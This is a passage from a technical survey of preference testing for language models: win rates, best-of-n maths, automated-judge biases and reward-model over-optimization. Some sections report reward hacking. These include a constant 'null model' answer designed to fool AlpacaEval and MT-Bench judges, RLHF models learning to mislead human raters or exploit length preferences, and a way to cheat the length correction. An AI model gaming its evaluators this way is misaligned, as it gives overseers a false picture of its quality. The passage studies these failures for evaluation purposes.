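Two models, A and B, could each beat the SFT model 70 percent of the time even if A beats B on every prompt. This happens when the SFT model's answer to each prompt is either better than both of theirs or worse than both. Only a direct comparison would show that A is better, and *RLAIF vs. RLHF* is more convincing because it includes one.

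The tie applied to summaries and helpfulness. In a separate dialogue test, judges rated 88 percent of the AI-feedback model's answers harmless, compared with 76 percent for the human-feedback model and 64 percent for the SFT model. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) also concludes that AI feedback can match human feedback on summaries and dialogue at much lower cost, though it adds that AI feedback raises many of the same concerns. Neither result rules out Sharma and colleagues' objection that a language model good enough to choose between summaries might have made an even better teacher if it had written them.

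### What a win rate is worth in extra samples

An SFT model can achieve a 75 percent win rate against itself without further training. Suppose we sample three answers from the model, keep the one a scorer rates highest, and compare it with a fourth answer from the same model, using the same scorer as the judge. Each of the four answers is equally likely to be the best because they all come from the same model. The fourth answer therefore beats the other three 25 percent of the time, and the best of the three wins the remaining 75 percent.

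The same argument works for any number of samples. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, prove that the best of $n$ samples beats a single sample with probability

$$w=\frac{n}{n+1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n=\frac{w}{1-w}$$

The odds of winning equal the number of samples. Odds of 3 to 1 correspond to the best of three samples, and odds of 9 to 1 to the best of nine.

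Picking the best sample also changes how often the system gives each possible answer, so it has a KL divergence from the original model. Suppose that an answer is better than a fraction $u$ of what the model would write. Best-of-$n$ makes that answer $n u^{n-1}$ times as likely as before. With three samples, the very best answers become three times as likely, a middling answer with $u=0.5$ becomes 0.75 times as likely, and one with $u=0.1$ almost disappears, at 0.03 times. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the answers that best-of-$n$ selects:

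$$\log n+(n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

because $\log u$ averages $-1/n$ over the selected answers. For the best of three, this comes to 0.43.

| Win rate over the starting model | Samples needed | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 2 | 0.19 |
| 75% | 3 | 0.43 |
| 80% | 4 | 0.64 |
| 90% | 9 | 1.31 |
| 95% | 19 | 2.00 |
| 99% | 99 | 3.61 |

By this measure, InstructGPT's 73.4 percent win rate over its SFT model corresponds to choosing the best of about 2.8 answers, and the AI-feedback model's 71 percent on summaries to the best of about 2.4. The last few points of win rate are so hard to get because, as the table shows, going from 95 to 99 percent takes 80 more samples.

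The conversion assumes that one perfectly consistent scorer both picks the answer and judges the contest, with no ties. In practice, a reward model would pick and people would judge. InstructGPT's reward models predicted about 72 percent of their own labelers' choices. If the errors were equally likely on every pair, labelers would prefer the best of three only 0.72 × 0.75 + 0.28 × 0.25, or about 61 percent, of the time. The real figure would probably be higher, since reward models mispredict people's choices mostly on close pairs. Even so, matching a 73.4 percent win rate would take more than three samples, perhaps many more, so the conversion gives only the minimum number of samples.

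The best of three samples beats a single sample from the same model 75 percent of the time, whether the model is excellent or terrible. The figure applies only when both sides come from the same model. A win rate over the starting model therefore shouldn't be read as a measure of quality, for this reason as well.

Best-of-$n$ is itself useful to compare against. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) calls it a strong baseline that requires no additional training, though it means generating $n$ answers each time instead of one. Gui and colleagues prove that no other method with the same KL divergence could beat its win rate by even one percentage point, if the scorer is right. A trained model that wins 75 percent of the time with a KL divergence far above 0.43 has therefore changed more than it needed to.

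On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, choosing the best of eight samples gave a high win rate while keeping answers close to their original length. Other training methods reached comparable win rates only by changing the answers more, and the extra change can be visible. Gui and colleagues caution that KL divergence is a rough guide to this change, because models with similar estimated values sometimes gave answers of very different lengths.

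### Rankings that change with the opponent

The strength of the baseline affects how well a test can tell other models apart. Suppose one model leads another by 100 Elo points. If the baseline is as good as the weaker model, the two models beat it 50 and 64 percent of the time. If it is 400 points worse than the weaker model, they beat it 91 and 95 percent of the time. The gap shrinks from 14 percentage points to 4, and a tester with 800 prompts per model would need nearly four times as many to detect it as reliably. OpenAI chose its SFT baseline because it performed near the middle of the field, which was a good choice statistically.

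In this example, the better model comes out ahead against both baselines. This follows if preferences are *transitive*, meaning that a judge who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and if the strength of each preference fits the Bradley-Terry model. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested this with language models as judges in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They had GPT-4 Turbo compare every pair of 20 models from AlpacaEval, then used each model in turn as the baseline, which produced 20 rankings.

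Only 20 percent of the models kept the same position in all 20 rankings. On average, two rankings agreed on 61 percent of positions. A developer could therefore change a model's rank by choosing a different baseline, without changing any of the model's answers.

On individual requests, GPT-4 Turbo's preferences among three models violated transitivity between 4 and 8 percent of the time, depending on which three were compared. The rate was highest when the models were about equally good. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker judge, the rate was 21 to 23 percent, largely because its choices depended on which answer came first. Some violations remained even when GPT-4 Turbo gave the same verdict in both orders, so answer order doesn't explain all of them.

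Averaged over all requests, the win rates contained no cycles, but they did have milder inconsistencies. For example, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o each won half of their comparisons with the other, so they should have had the same win rate against Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4o beat it 68 percent of the time, and GPT-4 Turbo beat it 72 percent of the time.

Some of the instability is probably noise. With 805 requests, each win rate has a margin of error of up to about 3 points, so a 4-point discrepancy is weak evidence by itself. Nearly tied models will also swap places between rankings even if the judge's true preferences are transitive. The 20 percent figure shows that exact positions are unreliable, but not how much of this comes from non-transitive preferences.

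Xu and colleagues recommend a round-robin tournament, in which every model is compared with every other and a Bradley-Terry fit turns the results into one score per model. They checked the resulting ranking against Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between answers from two unnamed models. After a correction for length, the standard AlpacaEval ranking had a Kendall correlation of 82.1 percent with the Arena's, and the tournament's had 86.3 percent. That means AlpacaEval put 173 of the 190 pairs of models in the same order as the Arena, and the tournament put 177.

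The tournament agrees with the Arena's order on only four more pairs than AlpacaEval does. Correcting for length improved agreement more. Without that correction, AlpacaEval matched the Arena on only about 155 pairs and the tournament on about 160. A tester with time to fix only one thing should probably correct for length.

Tournaments also require many comparisons. Twenty models make 190 pairings, or about 153,000 comparisons on AlpacaEval's requests, and showing the judge each pair in both orders doubles that number. Adding the twentieth model takes 19 new pairings, while a fixed baseline needs one. Xu and colleagues reduce the 19 to 5 with a method borrowed from chess tournaments. The new model first meets an opponent with a similar score. After each match, the tester updates the new model's score and picks the next opponent to match it. The results were almost as good as those of the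 full tournament.

### Choosing an opponent for the question

A tournament suits a public ranking, but for a team that wants to know whether its own training worked, the best baseline is usually the same model before that training. Huo and colleagues used this baseline in 2025 when they trained one SFT model with ten different reward models. Because every trained model started from the same SFT model, they could attribute differences in win rate to the reward models.

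Zhang, Liu and colleagues instead compared their 8-billion-parameter Llama models with GPT-4, a baseline that readers know from other papers. But an opponent that strong compresses differences in win rate as much as a weak one does. The models trained with their two labeling methods had win rates of 14.4 and 16.6 percent, a difference of only 2.2 points. The second model's odds of winning were about 18 percent higher, which is still a modest gain but a more noticeable one than the difference in points suggests.

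In their 2026 tests, Hosseini and colleagues used a third kind of opponent, a fixed reference answer for each prompt. Every method then faces the same text, so the baseline adds no randomness, but a 50 percent win rate no longer means "no improvement". On Reddit summaries, the plain SFT model already beat the reference answers 62.9 percent of the time, and the main new method reached 73.5 percent. A reader who saw only the second figure would overestimate the method's improvement, because the SFT model already had most of that lead. If the odds of winning multiply across comparisons, the method would beat the SFT model itself about 62 percent of the time.

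Publishing the SFT model's score alongside the new model's solves this problem and takes only one more run of the test. For models without an SFT version, such as some Olmo 3 variants, a tester has to use the base model instead and take particular care over its prompt, temperature and number of turns.

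## Can a language model stand in for the human judge?

Many preference tests now use a language model as the judge, chiefly because people are slow and expensive. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) reported that an experiment with human feedback took days and cost $3,150, compared with hours and $70 when language models replaced the labelers. Most of the human cost was a one-time payment of about $3,000 for training comparisons. But judging each finished model cost another $242, so comparing 20 versions would have cost almost $5,000 with human judges and about $200 with automated ones.

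An automated judge is an ordinary language model given a prompt that contains judging instructions, the user's request and two answers under neutral labels such as "Assistant A" and "Assistant B". The model then writes which answer is better, or that they are tied, often with a short explanation. Some testers instead use the probability the model gives to each label, so one comparison can count as 0.7 of a win, for example. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, ran every comparison with the answers in both orders and counted a win only if the same answer won both times.

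### Agreement with people on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench

AlpacaEval grew out of AlpacaFarm. Its 805 requests come from five public test sets, which the AlpacaFarm team combined to resemble what visitors had typed into a demo of Alpaca, an early open chatbot. Across 11 systems, win rates on these requests closely tracked win rates on 200 real requests from the demo. AlpacaEval originally compared systems against text-davinci-003 and later against GPT-4 Turbo, which also became the judge.

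AlpacaFarm compared its automated judge, a pool of 13 combinations of models and prompts, with the majority vote of three crowdworkers. The judge agreed with the majority 65 percent of the time, about as often as another crowdworker did (66 percent).

Similar agreement on individual pairs doesn't guarantee similar win rates, however. The team also had people and the automated judge compare the same models with text-davinci-003:

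| Model | Automated win rate | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.0% | 69.8% |
| ChatGPT | 61.4% | 52.9% |
| SFT model (LLaMA 7B) | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| text-davinci-001 | 24.4% | 32.5% |
| Base model (LLaMA 7B) | 11.3% | 6.5% |

The human and automated judges rank the five models in the same order, but the automated judge's win rates are 5 to 9 points higher for some models and 5 to 9 points lower for others. The automated judge is therefore better at ranking models than at estimating how often people would choose them.

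MT-Bench has only 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, math and coding. Each question has a follow-up. For example, one question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Zheng and colleagues recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, to compare answers from six models. On the initial questions, GPT-4 agreed with a human judge 85 percent of the time, while two human judges agreed with each other 81 percent.

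These figures leave out ties and the pairs on which GPT-4's verdict changed with the order of the answers. Together, these made up more than a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people. With them included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66 percent of the time, and people agreed with each other 63 percent of the time. GPT-4 still did as well as another person, but the task was much less clear-cut than the 85 percent figure suggests.

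The six models also differed a lot in quality, from GPT-4 down to a base model, LLaMA 13B. GPT-4 agreed with people about 70 percent of the time when the models were closely matched and nearly 100 percent of the time when they were most unequal. A preference-trained model and the SFT model it started from are often fairly close in quality, so testers comparing them should probably expect agreement nearer 70 percent.

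A benchmark can also rank models well overall but fail to tell similar ones apart. LMSYS (2024), the group behind Chatbot Arena, checked MT-Bench and length-corrected AlpacaEval on 20 leading models. Each benchmark's rankings had a correlation of about 91 percent with the Arena's, but AlpacaEval could separate 83 percent of model pairs with 95 percent confidence, while MT-Bench could separate only 23 percent.

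Automated judges partly reward style. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of LLaMA 7B, one on about 3,000 selected conversations and the other on a far larger collection. GPT-4 gave them almost the same average grade on MT-Bench, 5.95 and 6.00 out of 10, but they scored 37 and 47 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The smaller set had apparently taught the model to write in a style that GPT-4 graded almost as highly, but had taught it much less knowledge.

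GPT-4 even misjudged answers to math problems it could solve. In 20 trials, it accepted a wrong answer 14 times. This fell to 6 when it was prompted to work out the answer before judging, and to 3 when the prompt included a solution it had produced separately. On the hard pairs in *JudgeBench* (2024), a judge using the later GPT-4o picked the better answer only 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing, even though it was also prompted to write its own answer first.

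### The order of the answers

Language models used as judges in 2023 tended to favor the answer shown first. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each MT-Bench question twice, which gave them pairs of similar quality, and showed each pair to three models in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65 percent of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46 percent and Claude-v1 in 24 percent. Claude-v1 was partly responding to the label "Assistant A", since its consistency rose to 56 percent when the researchers renamed the assistants.

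Newer judges vary widely in how much the order of the answers affects their verdicts. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50 percent. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12.5 for the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Testers who find that one model is fair therefore can't assume that a smaller model from the same company is too.

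Some recent judges favor the second answer instead. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 pairs of summaries on which Claude Haiku 4.5's choice depended on their order. The model picked whichever summary came second both times in 794 of these pairs, and whichever came first both times in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such pairs and a much weaker preference for the second summary.

A judge can also be unreliable without favoring either position overall, because switches toward the first answer can cancel out switches toward the second. Testers can detect this by counting how many verdicts change when they swap the answers. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) did this for 1,120 pairs and found inconsistent verdicts on 25 percent of them for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44 percent for a small Qwen model and 76 percent for Llama 3 8B. At that rate, Llama 3 8B would give a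 stable verdict on only about 270 pairs.

Other recent tests found similar problems. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which covers advertising in chatbot answers, eight judges had an average error rate of 31 percent after a swap, and the best had 24 percent. Long answers can be harder still. In one dataset from *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o mini contradicted itself on 79 percent of pairs.

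These rates are less serious than they sound, because order mostly affects close pairs, which people often disagree about too. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) showed that order has most of its effect on close pairs, using texts that teachers had compared by how easy they were for students to understand. The study also found that a judge's overall consistency poorly predicted how well its ranking matched the teachers'.

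Swapping or shuffling the answers doesn't make the judge better at telling good answers from bad. Zheng and colleagues raised GPT-4's consistency from 65 to 77.5 percent by adding three sample judgments to its prompt. This made each call four times as expensive, and they warned that the more consistent verdicts might not be more accurate.

### Length and the corrected win rate

Automated judges often prefer longer answers, even when the extra text is useless. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding information, and inserted the reworded copy before the original list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 21 cases, while GPT-4 did so in only 2.

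AlpacaEval didn't originally correct for length because people had also preferred longer answers. This became a problem once developers began competing for places on the leaderboard. A preference for detail can be reasonable when answers vary naturally in length, but it stops being useful when a developer can win more often just by asking a model to write more.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, corrected AlpacaEval's win rates for length by fitting the judge's verdicts with

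$$P(\text{win})=\sigma\!\left(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi\,\tanh\frac{\Delta\ell}{\mathrm{sd}(\Delta\ell)}+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

where $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry model. The first two terms capture the general strength of the model $m$ and the baseline $b$. The last term allows for differences between requests, since a baseline may be much better at coding than at poetry, for example.

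The middle term captures length. $\Delta\ell$ is the difference in length between the two answers, and dividing it by its standard deviation puts all models on a similar scale. The tanh function limits the effect of extreme differences. One standard deviation of extra length counts as 0.76 and three count as 0.995, so making answers even longer has almost no further effect. To get the corrected win rate, the researchers set this term to zero and average the resulting probabilities over all requests.

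Suppose a model is exactly as good as the baseline, its answers are one standard deviation longer, and $\phi$ is 0.6. The length term is then 0.46, which gives a raw win rate of 61 percent. Removing the term lowers the win rate to 50 percent.

A developer could cheat the length correction by cutting short every answer on which a model did badly. The regression would then attribute those losses to length, and the correction would remove them. To prevent this, the researchers slightly penalized large values of $\phi$, so the fit attributes a loss to the model's quality first.

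Before the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9 percent when its prompt asked for concise answers and 64.3 percent when it asked for as much detail as possible. The correction narrowed this range to between 41.9 and 51.6 percent. It also raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98, though the increase was just short of statistical significance. The win rate of Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were about a third shorter than GPT-4 Turbo's, rose from 29.0 to 40.4 percent. Open models trained with RLHF fell furthest in the ranking, and they may have learned to exploit the judge's preference for length.

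The correction worked less well for some other models. For an earlier version of GPT-4, the gap between concise and detailed answers fell only from 13.8 points to 12.2. Some of the remaining gap may reflect a real difference in quality, because asking for a concise answer can also remove useful information.

### A constant answer that beat real ones

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) tested a more extreme form of cheating with a "null model", which gives the same response to every request. The response has nothing to do with the request, so any person would consider it useless, but the researchers designed it to mislead the automated judge. The null model achieved a length-corrected win rate of 86.5 percent on AlpacaEval and scored 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, where Zheng and colleagues had reported 8.99 for GPT-4.

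The researchers designed the text without access to the benchmarks' requests, so keeping the requests secret wouldn't have prevented the attack. Correcting for length didn't prevent it either, because a correction can remove only the effect of a feature that testers have thought to measure, and the null model relied on something else.

This is a failure of *validity*, meaning that the score didn't measure what the testers wanted it to. A high win rate from an automated judge therefore doesn't prove that a model is even minimally useful. A person who read a few of the answers would have noticed immediately that they were all the same and irrelevant. The result doesn't show that ordinary models get their scores this way, since nobody would train a model to give everyone the same irrelevant answer.

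### Favoring its own answers

In tests by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10 percent higher win rate than human judges did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a 25 percent higher rate. But both also favored some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favor itself. The researchers concluded that they had too little data to tell whether *self-preference* was real.

A judge may pick its own answer because that answer is better, so later studies used questions with known correct answers, or had other models decide which answer was better. They counted only the cases in which the judge picked its own inferior answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, found a flaw in this approach. A model that gets a question wrong probably finds it hard, so it might pick the wrong answer even if another model had written it.

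They added a control. For each question on which judge $J$ had given an inferior answer $o_J$, they found another model's answer $o_K$ that was also inferior to the same reference answer $o_R$. They then calculated

$$\Delta=s_J(x,o_J,o_R)-s_J(x,o_K,o_R)$$

where $s_J$ is the probability that the judge votes for the inferior answer. If the judge is merely confused by the question, it should be about equally likely to pick either inferior answer, and $\Delta$ should be close to zero. A positive average means that it favors its own answer in particular.

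Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to reproductions of four earlier studies. About half the results lost statistical significance, and on average the judge's difficulty with the questions accounted for about 90 percent of the measured self-preference. For example, Qwen2.5 7B gave its own inferior answers to AlpacaEval requests an average probability of 37.6 percent, of which 4.9 points remained after the control.

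But some models were still biased. On the same requests, Gemma 2 9B favored its own inferior answers by 22.9 points. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the remaining bias was around zero for the three smallest and rose to 11.9 points for the 32-billion-parameter version. The earlier studies had overstated the problem, but testers should still avoid letting a model judge its own answers. Using a judge from another company is a sensible precaution, though it may have its own biases.

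### Answers in other languages

In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) had seven judges, including GPT-5.1, choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to questions in 15 languages. The judges did best in European languages, worse in Asian ones and worst in Swahili and Yoruba, where Llama 3.3 70B and a smaller Qwen model did little better than chance. The differences between languages were larger in subjects such as psychology and business than in mathematics and engineering.

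The researchers also had the judges compare an English answer with one in another language. Most judges favored the English answer, whether or not it was correct. Suppose a judge is right 90 percent of the time when the correct answer is in English and 60 percent when it is in Swahili. Its overall accuracy is 75 percent, but a model that answers Swahili questions in English would gain an unfair advantage.

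Judges may favor English because they prefer predictable text and English is usually the most predictable to them. Zhou, Luo and colleagues measured predictability using perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable to a model. Perplexity explained only part of the bias, since judges still favored English when the difference in perplexity was the same. Swapping the order of the answers won't remove this bias, so a tester comparing models in several languages should check the judge in each one.

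### Judges that are consistent but wrong

A language model can score answers consistently and still disagree with human judges. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small open models and nine people scored 300 answers from 0 to 100. Llama 3 8B gave an answer the same score all three times in 97 percent of cases, and Qwen2.5 7B did so in 92 percent. But their scores correlated with the average human score at only 0.28 and 0.34, and Llama's were 23 points too high on average. The people agreed with one another almost perfectly. The answers came from a very small version of GPT-2, so stronger judges may do better on more ordinary answers.

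Agreement between different judges seems like better evidence, but they can share the same mistakes. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, compared five language models with three human raters on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. The average correlations between raters were:

| Quality rated | Two models | Two people | A model and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
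| Acceptable language | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

On the first two qualities, the models agreed with each other about as much as people did, but they agreed with people much less. Their agreement with people was much higher on task quality, which covers requirements that a rater can verify. In a separate set of pairwise comparisons of health advice, the models' agreement with one another, corrected for chance, was about 3.5 times their agreement with people.

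Adding more judges doesn't solve this problem. Averaging cancels errors that differ from judge to judge but preserves errors they share. Mukherjee and colleagues found that larger groups of judges moved closer to the models' common opinion. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) found something similar on 50 medical answers. Four language models were all more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians, and combining the models' votes did not bring the verdicts closer to the clinicians'.

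Judges also differ in quality, so it can help to give some of them more weight. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, added a factor $\gamma_k$ to the Bradley-Terry model for each judge $k$:

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\sigma\big(\gamma_k(s_A-s_B)\big)$$

If A leads B by 1 point, a judge with $\gamma=2$ picks A 88 percent of the time and a judge with $\gamma=0.5$ picks A 62 percent of the time. Treating the two judges as equal biases the scores, and collecting more comparisons narrows the confidence intervals without removing the bias. In simulations, the intervals therefore missed the true scores more often as the data grew.

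The weighted method improved agreement with human preferences on several benchmarks. But it estimates each judge's factor without any human verdicts, so it gives more weight to judges that distinguish models clearly on a scale the judges themselves determine. If all the judges prefer confident wrong answers to cautious correct ones, the method cannot detect this.

Low agreement between model judges and people can also come partly from inconsistency among the people. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three model judges rated how comprehensive some legal reasoning was, and agreed with one another far more than three human annotators did (0.41 versus 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement). Across the criteria rated, the model judges' correlations with the average human score were only 0.16 to 0.33. The study concludes, plausibly, that the model judges were following a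 shared pattern of their own, but no judge could have closely matched such inconsistent human ratings.

### When the trainer is also the judge

The risks are greater when the same language model both provides the training feedback and judges the final test. The new model can learn the judge's mistaken preferences during training and then score higher in the test because of them. In Sharma and colleagues' experiments, for example, GPT-4 did both.

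AlpacaFarm used reinforcement learning to train an SFT model on feedback from a pool of simulated labelers, with random errors added to imitate human inconsistency. The model's win rate rose from 37 to 47 percent when the same pool judged it without the added errors, but was almost unchanged when people judged it, going from 44 to 43 percent. Using the same method with human feedback raised the win rate among human judges to 55 percent.

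Feedback from a single GPT-4 prompt worked better, raising the human win rate to 50 percent, so a language model's feedback can produce real improvements. But GPT-4 was a misleading judge of models trained on its own feedback. Its win rates showed no sign of over-optimization, while human win rates eventually fell when the team optimized models too hard against a reward model trained on human preferences. GPT-4 also rated best-of-1024 sampling far above reinforcement learning, while people preferred reinforcement learning.

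Dubois, Li and colleagues suspected that inconsistent labels partly caused the fall in human win rates. Human labelers often contradict each other and themselves, which makes the reward model less accurate and easier to exploit. GPT-4's choices varied much less, so a reward model could learn them more accurately. When the team added random errors to simulated feedback, it also led to over-optimization.

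Using a different model as the judge may not prevent bias if the two models are related. *Preference Leakage* (2025) describes how a judge can give a higher score than an unrelated judge would when the tested model was trained on data from a model related to the judge. The judge isn't scoring its own answers, but it may recognize and favor features that the tested model learned from that related model. A notice on Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval Leaderboard* similarly cautions that GPT-4 and Claude may favor models fine-tuned on their outputs.

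A team can reduce the problem by using an unrelated model for the final test, but AlpacaFarm's results suggest that it should also have people judge at least the SFT model and the finished model. Two such tests would have cost about $500 at 2023 prices and shown that people could not see the ten-point gain.

### What a check against people should report

A study that uses an automated judge should compare the judge's verdicts with people's on a random sample of its own pairs. Zheng and colleagues' figure of 85 percent agreement applies to GPT-4, MT-Bench and six models from 2023, and there is little reason to expect the same figure elsewhere. *Reliability without Validity* ranked 21 judges on three benchmarks, and 11 of them moved four or more places between benchmarks.

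Agreement also depends on the quality being judged. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports correlations between human and automated ratings of 0.60 for how guarded an answer was and 0.14 for how deferential it was. A model that judges guardedness well may therefore be almost useless for judging deference. Tatsu Lab's *alpaca eval* states that AlpacaEval's automated judges may favor style over factual accuracy and that the benchmark doesn't measure the risks a model could cause.

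An agreement rate means little without two comparisons. One is the agreement expected by chance, which *Cohen's kappa* removes:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_{\text{observed}}-p_{\text{chance}}}{1-p_{\text{chance}}}$$

In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests chatbots for undesirable behavior, an automated judge agreed with six annotators 86.7 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. This implies that chance alone would have produced about 54 percent agreement. The annotators agreed with each other about as much as the judge agreed with them. Judges from two other companies also rescored the same responses, which is a useful check for self-preference.

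Agreement between a model and people must be measured against the same reference as agreement among people. Mukherjee and colleagues found that a model's correlation with individual people on task quality was 0.42, below the 0.47 between two people. When they compared the models with the average of three people, the correlation rose to 0.52, because an average contains less random error. Comparing that 0.52 with the 0.47 between two individuals could wrongly suggest that the models were better judges than people.

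The sample should also be large enough for the tester to report a useful margin of error. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), for example, validated an automated judge on 892 checks of scientific work and reported a kappa of 0.82 ± 0.05 between the judge and five experts' combined labels. Kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.82 to 0.91.

For preference tests, a study should also report which model the judge's errors favor. Suppose an automated judge prefers the new model on 60 of 100 pairs and people disagree with 20 of its verdicts, so agreement is 80 percent. If 10 of the 20 errors favored each model, people also preferred the new model on 60 pairs. But if 15 of them favored the new model, people preferred it on only 50 pairs, and its lead came entirely from the judge's errors.

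A tester can use this comparison to correct the automated win rate, but the number of human verdicts limits how precise the correction can be. With 200 human verdicts and 80 percent agreement, a simple correction has a margin of error of about 6.2 points, even if the automated judge has compared an unlimited number of pairs. The human verdicts alone would give a margin of about 6.8 points. More advanced statistical methods can narrow the margin further, but a tester who wants to know how often people prefer a model still needs a fairly large number of human verdicts.

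## What happens when models are trained to win the test?

Checking an automated judge against people helps only if the people judge well, and preference training can make judging harder. Training optimizes nearly the same quantity the test measures, because both depend on the choices of similar people.

Training a model to win judges' votes is harmless when judges can see everything that matters in an answer. Ziegler and colleagues' labelers wanted happier story continuations and could recognize them by reading, so a model that learned to win their votes also learned the task. Training becomes a problem when some feature attracts votes without making the answer better. When neither model has been trained on preferences, judges' mistakes mostly add noise to the comparison. But preference training rewards a model for whatever judges overrate, so their mistakes begin to favor that model.

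Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three measures of an answer: whether it is correct, whether a person with limited time approves of it, and how a reward model scores it. Developers want correct answers, preference tests measure approval, and training raises the score. If the score rises while approval falls, the model is over-optimized, and people who compare the new answers will notice. If approval rises while correctness stays the same, the preference test will wrongly show an improvement.

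### Over-optimizing the reward model

Stiennon and colleagues demonstrated over-optimization with Reddit summaries. They trained models against one early reward model, using a range of KL penalties, and had labelers compare the summaries with human-written ones. Light training improved the summaries, as the reward model predicted. With heavier training, the predicted preference kept rising while the labelers' actual preference fell, until the two became anti-correlated.

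The reward model's scores had become useless for summaries unlike those in its training data. Doubling the number of training comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8.

Measuring this curve in detail would take a huge number of human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the labelers with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the truth. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train and check smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against one of the smaller reward models and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

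If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where $\alpha$ reflects the early gain and $\beta$ the damage from going further. (This $\beta$ is not the price of the KL penalty.) Suppose that $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25 in best-of-n sampling. The gold score peaks at 1 when $d$ is 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. With about 22,000 answers, $d$ is 3 and the gold score is back down to 0.75. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

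The smaller reward model can go wrong in two ways. First, its scores contain noise, so optimization partly selects answers whose scores are too high by chance. If the noise varies as much as true quality does, only half of each gain in score reflects a gain in quality. Under simple assumptions about the noise, though, the gold score would still keep rising. The decline probably comes mainly from the second problem, which is answers unlike any in the training data. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout the training data, so the reward model keeps rewarding length after extra words stop helping.

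Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the gold score and reduced over-optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped a lot, but training on the same comparisons four times didn't help. A larger language model gained less from the training than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

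At a given KL divergence, the KL penalty let the model reach a higher score from the smaller reward model but not a higher gold score. In effect, the penalty only stopped training earlier. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may be sensitive to their training settings.

More recent work has found similar patterns. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits the win rates of models trained with DPO and related methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. Adding a length correction to the training objective didn't prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and derived a law that includes the amount of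 preference data and explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in their results.

### What fresh comparisons catch

A test with human judges is good at detecting over-optimization because the judges read the new answers and don't share the reward model's errors, so they vote against answers it scores too highly. An automated judge may miss the problem. In AlpacaFarm, win rates fell when humans judged the answers but not when GPT-4 did.

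A model can beat the SFT model even if it was trained for too long. In the best-of-n example, the model at $d=3$ is worse than the one at $d=2$ but still better than the starting model, which scores 0. To detect this, testers also need to compare the final model with versions saved earlier in training.

Fresh comparisons can also repair the reward model, which is one reason Anthropic updated its models every week. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each. Every round covers $d/k$, so the total gold score is

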